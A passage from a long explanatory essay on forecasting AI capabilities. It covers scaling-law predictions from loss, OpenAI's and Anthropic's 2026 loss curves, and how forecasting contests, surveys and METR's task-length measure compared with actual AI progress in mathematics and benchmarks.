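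A result from May 2026 shows why such controls matter. An unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* reports that the model did this without the elaborate scaffolding that most AI tools for mathematics rely on. People took the disproof as a sign of what the next generation of models could do.

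The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, he told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for a few profound ideas, and had it develop one of them. By the usual test, the ability was already latent in that model, though Ma's prompts included a hint.

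That hint may have helped a lot. Erdős had believed the conjecture, and some mathematicians think his authority led people to look for a proof instead of a counterexample. Someone who knows that the problem can be solved, and whether the conjecture is true or false, can skip the most discouraging part of the work. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Both sides can be right, since a higher chance of success per attempt is a real improvement even if an older model could eventually succeed.

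The Intrinsic Perspective argues that companies, including Anthropic, should have to check whether older models can reproduce their headline discoveries. This looks affordable for the October results. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, so trying 100 of the problems on an older model might cost $10,000 to $100,000. The older model should have no internet access, so that it can't look up the proofs. Most people would have to change their minds about what happened in October if it solved half the problems, while the case for a new ability would be much stronger, though still not conclusive, if it solved none.

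### Discoveries with public models

Two other results came from models that customers could use. In July the mathematician Terence Tao discussed an example found with Fable in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The Jacobian conjecture is a long-standing claim about when a transformation made of polynomials can be undone by another one, and the example shows that it is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the example quickly, but Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it, so the model or its user must have had some idea of where to look. Fable's safety filters presumably don't react to algebra, so an ordinary customer had something close to the full strength of Mythos 5 for this kind of work.

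Access to the company's own staff and computers could still matter for the largest projects. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Huxiu reports that the accompanying computer-checkable proof is about 17 million lines long.

Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the problem of finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. The algorithm uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified its output.

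OpenAI had released Astra only about a week earlier, so unless the three had early access, the ability can't have gone unused for more than a few days. That is a much shorter delay than one would expect if the obstacle had been finding the right prompt. The short delay weakens the case as evidence for the access explanation, even though people outside the company apparently made the discovery after release. Aaronson says this way of using AI has become standard in his field, so many specialists probably now try their favourite unsolved problems on each new model as soon as it comes out, and a new ability may not stay latent for long.

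## Predicting abilities from training loss and smaller models

Specialists now try their hardest problems on a new model within days of its release, so a developer that wants advance warning of an ability has to get it from smaller models or from measurements during training. Forecasters usually first predict the pretraining loss that a planned model will reach, then use that loss to predict how well the model will do on a task. The first step works very well for a company that knows its own training methods, but the second, which is needed to foresee new capabilities, is much less reliable.

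### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

The loss of a well-trained model falls with training compute *C* roughly as a power law:

$$L(C)=c+aC^{-b}.$$

The constant *c* is the unavoidable part of the loss. The rest, the avoidable loss, shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold. A forecaster trains several small models, finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit their losses, and uses those values to predict the loss of the planned model.

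The second step needs a curve that is flat while models are guessing, then rises, then levels off near a perfect score. Most forecasters use an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. On a test where guessing scores *g*, it is

$$\text{score}=g+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{(L-m)/w}}.$$

Here *m* is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and *w* determines how gradually the score rises. Finding *m* is difficult when every small model is still guessing.

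Take an invented exam with four options per question. Suppose that *c* is 1.6, that a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss, and that *w* is 0.1. The table compares two possible values of *m*:

| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Loss | Score if *m* = 2.0 | Score if *m* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 26.3% | 25.2% |
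| 1 million | 2.0 | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| 100 million | 1.8 | 91.1% | 62.5% |

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a developer who has trained only the first three models can't tell which column is right. On an exam of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by more than the 1.1 points between 26.3 and 25.2. Yet the fourth model will score either about 63 or about 34 per cent, depending on which column is right, and reaching 63 per cent takes 100 times more compute on one curve than on the other.

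### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to forecast a large model's performance before it finished training. Shortly after the training run began, the researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They fitted the power law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, without looking at partial results from GPT-4's run. The prediction was very accurate.

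They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers went straight from compute to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using

$$-\text{average}\left(\log(\text{pass rate})\right)=\alpha C^{-k}.$$

On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as one from 10 to 100. Progress on a hard problem therefore affects the average long before a user would notice it. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their predictions before training finished. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

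The forecast worked only because the small models could already solve the problems occasionally. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the researchers kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. They were forecasting how quickly rare successes would become common. The excluded problems are more like the abilities that surprise people. OpenAI hypothesised that the same law holds for them, but small models can't provide the data to check it.

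The report gives the hindsight neglect task as an example of what remained hard to predict. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man accepts a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $200. He would lose $70 on average, so the bet is bad even if he wins. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt first shows the model several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The model could fit these examples by judging either the odds or the outcome, but the two rules give different answers to the test question.

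OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they got larger. A likely reason is that larger models are better at picking up a pattern from a prompt, and they picked up the wrong one. GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse, and training more small models would only have made them more confident. Neither the sigmoid nor the power law for pass rates can represent this reversal, because each moves in only one direction.

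### Forecasts from public models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, and a public family usually comes in only three to five sizes. Pooling families helps only if the models are comparable, but the same amount of compute produces better models in some families than in others.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by measuring models on a scale of ability instead of compute. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted averages of these scores on which the models differed most. The first average, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Two more, which gave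 extra weight to mathematics and programming, raised the share to about 97 per cent.

If *S* stands for a model's position on these scales, the two steps become

$$S\approx\theta_f\log C+\nu_f,\qquad \text{score}\approx\sigma(\beta^{\top}S+\alpha),$$

where σ is the sigmoid. The values θ<sub>*f*</sub> and ν<sub>*f*</sub> belong to one family and describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability. The values β and α are the same for every family, so all 77 models can help to locate the curve for a difficult task.

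With so many models to compare, several abilities that had seemed to improve suddenly turned out to follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Ruan and colleagues could predict larger models' scores on these tasks from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 has ten times as many parameters, which suggests the method can predict scores for models roughly ten times larger. They could also predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models.

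Most strikingly, Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to precisely predict GPT-4's scores on tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so they had to work out GPT-4's position on the scales from its scores on simpler tests. A developer could use this method before release to estimate what a trained model can do with little effort spent on testing. It can't predict the abilities of a model that nobody has trained. All the models they tested already existed, although they published their fitted curves so that people could check them against later models.

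Another approach is to fine-tune small models that still score at chance when prompted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task raises scores above chance at a smaller scale than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning data lowers this threshold further. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the shift in the threshold, and used it to predict the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

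They tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. In the best cases they could correctly predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would do better than chance. That is a small increase, which would cut the avoidable loss by just under a fifth under the power law in the exam example above. Still, they were forecasting abilities that smaller models show no sign of under ordinary prompting, which is harder than what OpenAI attempted with HumanEval. The method requires training examples of the task, so it can forecast only abilities that someone has already thought of.

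### Why many scores don't follow a curve

Multiple-choice exams are among the most common tests of language models, but scores on them are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong answers.

Scale fairly predictably raises the probability of the right answer. To get a mark, however, the model has to give the right answer more probability than each of the wrong options. Here is an invented question on which a larger model improves and loses the mark:

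| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 20% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 1% | 25% |
| Probability of each of the other two options | 1% | 5% |
| Right option's share of the four | 40% | 36% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The small model puts most of its probability on words that aren't among the options. The large one has learned that the answer should be one of the four, so it is much more likely to give the right option and also the tempting wrong one. A forecaster would have to predict both changes. The pretraining loss doesn't help predict the second, because it depends only on the probability of the text that actually came next.

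Averaging over a whole exam removes some of this noise, but not if the model gives high probability to the same kind of wrong answer on many questions. Performance on programming problems may be easier to forecast partly because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and there are no listed wrong answers for the model to choose instead.

Other kinds of task are also hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data on 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed a predictable trend as models improved. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or were too noisy to show a trend. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different body of text, could also change the trend completely.

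Judging by these 46 tasks, someone who picks a task and extends a curve has less than an even chance of using the right kind of curve. The successes of Ruan and colleagues suggest better odds, but the difference may partly reflect which tasks each team looked at. Luck can also affect results even when the trend is clean. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, copies of one model had almost the same loss on their training text, but their scores on exam questions fell into separate groups.

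### OpenAI's record of its own loss

The 2026 evidence comes mainly from the two leading companies. On 22 November Pachocki published the loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5, and of one unreleased internal model.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of *e*<sup>−0.99</sup>, or 37 per cent. For GPT-4 the figures were about 0.91 and 40 per cent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, they were 0.761 and 47 per cent, and the internal model had reached 0.732 and 48 per cent.

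These changes are small compared with the gains in ability that came with them. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. The rise in marks, from 213 to 298 out of 400, is less dramatic but still large. The improvement seems to have come from pretraining, since OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did as well as the finished model on multiple-choice exam questions. Near 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

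Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the loss values. He expects more to appear when the loss reaches between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He tracks loss because it reflects a very wide range of abilities in one number, including some that nobody has tested yet.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was blunter, writing of the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted by Mowshowitz). This is a little too strong, because OpenAI's predictions for HumanEval amounted to predicting how well a model with GPT-4's loss would write short programs. But smaller models could sometimes write those programs, and nobody seems to have produced a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim for abilities that were new.

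### Whether the numbers mean what they seem to

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss over time. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year for three years, until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would have needed another five or six years to reach Astra's loss of 0.761, but it got there in about nine months.

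Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of code, and it has trained recent models more heavily on code, so their loss on that sample could fall much faster than their loss on text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

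Ivanov's results for open-weight models are some evidence against Ord's explanation, because they hardly changed when he measured loss on code instead of web text. But he had no access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than other developers did.

Mowshowitz also raises the question of how the models divide text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear that the chart corrects for the change. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same file into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token even if the total loss stays the same. If the new vocabulary produced 10 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole file exactly as well as before would see its loss per token rise from 0.90 to 1.00. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress in 2024 and account for part of the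 flat stretch. It couldn't have caused the later drop unless OpenAI had then switched to a smaller vocabulary.

A third possibility is that the drop is real and has an ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that people in the field widely believed OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI could have applied a backlog of improvements, along with computing power it had been unable to use well. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and it fits the timing.

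If gw is right, outsiders were poorly placed to carry out even the first step, predicting the loss. The power law that predicted GPT-4's loss holds only while the training method stays the same. OpenAI's researchers could refit it whenever they improved the method, but outsiders saw only dates and losses, from which they couldn't tell that the method had changed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the drop in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods.

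At Anthropic, better methods seem to have mattered most. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses since 2023. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less. Outsiders had generally assumed more compute, so forecasts based on their assumptions would have got the loss wrong at the first step.

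### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is that reinforcement learning can then add a great deal without changing it. He scored OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
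|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points in less than a year between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. They gained another 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and Astra, while loss fell by 0.141. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite a clearly lower loss, so a forecast based on loss alone would have wrongly ranked it above o3.

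The two models that improved without a lower loss, o1 and o3, are reasoning models. A base model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning, so its loss is a poor guide to what a model can do with several pages of reasoning. Loss should be a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that its models can complete more tasks without a written chain of thought as their loss falls.

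*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Mowshowitz had earlier complained, similarly, that a measure of pretraining misses at least half the picture. The relation between loss and ability has also changed over time. According to 机器之心, the research group METR found that the capability index had not accelerated to match the much faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026.

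Anthropic's figures are more encouraging for forecasters, at least over short periods. The company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so one can't compare the values with OpenAI's. The last column of the table gives the score that one would expect from the loss alone, using a straight line fitted to the seven models from 2026:

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Index expected from the line |
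|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 155.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 | 155.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | 171.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 172.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 175.6 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 | 178.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 178.9 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 | 182.3 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 | 185.6 |

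For the 2026 models, the line is within 2.6 points of every score. A fairer test is to leave out the November model and fit the line to the other six. This predicts a score of 184.8 for the November model, which scored 186.3. For the two Claude Sonnet models, whose post-training was one or two years older, the line is too high by 15 and 25 points.

Lower loss may not explain all of the improvement, even though the line fits well. Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training through 2026 as well, and a line fitted to models from one period includes that progress in the apparent effect of loss. This doesn't make the forecast worse as long as both continue to improve together. The forecast would fail if the company changed its post-training sharply, as OpenAI did when it introduced reasoning models. Ivanov's equation partly allows for this by including the release date, but he fitted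 it after the fact, and a release date can't be used to predict a new method.

### Forecasting the next model

Suppose a forecaster at the beginning of December 2026 wanted to predict when OpenAI would reach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will drop from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, which puts the date between February and March 2027. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the date would be between spring 2028 and spring 2029. OpenAI's researchers can narrow these dates considerably, because they know what they plan to train and can test the method on small models first.

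A broad average of abilities is the next easiest to predict. If Anthropic trained a model with a loss of 0.215, the line through its 2026 models would give a score of about 191. An error of more than a few points would be surprising unless the company changed how it trains models after pretraining. The date of such a model is less certain than its score because it depends on decisions as well as technology. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

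Nobody can tell from an index of 191 whether the model will be able to find a particular kind of flaw in a program or design a particular kind of molecule. Predicting that requires a test of the ability and a small model that occasionally passes it. With both, a forecast over a thousandfold increase in compute has worked at least once, for GPT-4's programming. When every existing model fails the test, fine-tuning has in favourable cases allowed forecasts for models trained with four times as much compute. Beyond that, nobody can reliably predict when an ability will appear, and if no test covers the ability, there are no scores to fit a curve to.

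Having a test for an ability isn't always enough to predict it. OpenAI's staff were already testing their models on open mathematical problems, and they could probably have forecast a loss of 0.76 quite accurately from small models. But models score zero on an open problem until one solves it, and many different sigmoids fit a series of zeros, so the staff couldn't have used those scores to predict whether a model with that loss would solve the problem.

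## How well people have forecast AI capabilities

Fitting a curve to AI performance requires a model that sometimes succeeds, but people can estimate the probability of any outcome, even that AI will solve an open problem that every model has failed. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts, and these records are the best measure of how surprising recent progress was.

### Scoring a probability

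A forecaster who gave an event a 20 per cent chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it happened. We can judge such forecasts only over many questions, using a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which works for people as well as for models. In its simplest form, someone who gives an event probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 per question.

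The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the penalty they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. When they forecast a range for a quantity, such as a test score, nine in ten of their 90 per cent ranges should contain the true value. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

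### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

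| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results fell far out in the tails of the forecasts. If the 90 per cent ranges were well calibrated and the questions unrelated, two or more misses in four would happen about 5 per cent of the time. But both scores depended on progress in language models, so the two misses are closer to one surprise than to two separate ones. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of the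 group's forecast for 2026.

Google published the 50.3 per cent result on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high a day earlier. The same forecasters expected the record to pass 50 per cent in 2025, about three years later than it did. That is still a bad miss, but the error in timing describes the mistake better than the 38-point gap does.

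Google's model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers took a majority vote among its answers. The gain therefore came from both scale and elicitation. GPT-3's users had discovered step-by-step reasoning a year before the contest opened, but the MATH scores available to the forecasters came from models that hadn't used it.

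Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, and the forecasts were good. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6 per cent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He attributed about 8 points of the gain on MATH to fine-tuning GPT-4 on solutions written out in steps, which OpenAI had done only to get a consistent format. Most of the gain on MMLU came from scale.

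### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI and biology. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Participants made forecasts, tried to change each other's minds, and could then revise their forecasts.

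By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve. The penalties below apply the Brier formula to them:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
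| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Both groups would have done better on all four by answering 50 per cent.

Superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biology. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. They were cautious about AI but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 when they had expected $3.50 to $4.50.

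Some of the experts' advantage on MATH came from knowing about a recent result. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 score at 55 per cent, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva, which came out around the time the forecasts were due, while some experts knew about it.

### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

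Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers for predictions, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
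| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. But their forecasts of the benchmark results were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected it later, so a belief in fast progress doesn't explain why the forecasts were accurate.

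The forecasters were less accurate about AI's consequences outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 per cent when the true figure was about 0.6 per cent.

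The AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the end of December, but progress has already exceeded other forecasts for the same date. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts that he and others made for an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In August 2025 he predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had been right about the 2025 figure with less information, so accuracy evidently depends a lot on who is asked.

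### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress on a scale that, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. It times human experts on software, machine-learning and security tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human working time is used here as a measure of a task's difficulty, and that models usually finish much faster than people do.

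In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2's was two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper. Extending the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a forecast for each later model's release date:

| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling predicts | METR's estimate |
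|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 h 35 min | About 12 h |

METR's estimates are rough. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives a 95 per cent interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the Opus 4.5 result alone could still fit the old trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is too high to fit that trend.

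METR has since revised its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 under the old method, so the apparent speed depends partly on the choice of tasks. Long forecasts are sensitive to the doubling time. Going from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.7 doublings, which would be complete in the summer of 2029 at seven months each, or in late 2027 at 131 days each.

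Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's 2025 survey, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The new guess may be impossible to score, because METR, where she now works, says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

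### Forecasts that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was one of the better forecasts of the period, although it predicted faster progress than has occurred. It described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years, and assumed that time horizons would grow faster and faster. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the scenario projected a time horizon of four hours at 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. By April 2026, the longest METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The scenario also predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-Bench by the middle of 2025, when the best score was about 75 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the scenario's writers, estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed they described.

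Forecasts of practical use have been both too high and too low. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares how much US businesses told the Census Bureau they expected to use AI with how much they did. At first they adopted it more slowly than they had predicted, then faster, and recently at about the predicted rate.

A stronger challenge is that someone could forecast METR's time horizon perfectly and still badly overestimate how much real work a model can take over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that their models complete with 80 per cent success. Extrapolating METR's measure gives task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times those in either company's data. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and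 that models do worse on messy tasks.

Forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks published estimates of when AI will match people in every area. In 2025 almost everyone who revised an estimate moved it later, but between January and April 2026 everyone who revised one moved it earlier. Forecasters who always underestimated progress would have moved their estimates earlier in both periods. Since 2021, forecasts of test scores in language, mathematics and security have mostly been too low, but forecasts of robustness to altered images, public concern and the use of AI at work show no such pattern.

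### What the forecasters got wrong

Forecasters seem to have underestimated what developers would get from a given amount of compute more often than they underestimated the amount itself. The evidence about the amount is thin, because Steinhardt's reviews leave out his contest's questions about it, but outsiders generally assumed that Anthropic had used more compute for its 2026 models than it had. Even Steinhardt, who expected gains from larger models, forgot that developers would also train them on more text.

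New training methods caused more forecasting errors. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The hedge was reasonable, but it led him to underestimate progress. He also misjudged low scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2 to 4 per cent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases.

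Other errors came from misjudging which skills a result would require. Many respondents to the 2025 survey doubted that models could devise truly new biological threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the chance that a model would earn OpenAI's high rating another way, by giving enough help to someone with basic training. On Cybench, some respondents wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm regulators, an error that a better understanding of the models wouldn't have corrected.

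The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium Prize problem. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years before the median date. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

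### Whether insiders did better

Inside access clearly helps forecasters when the model already exists. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the persuasion tournament commented on Steinhardt's second review that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

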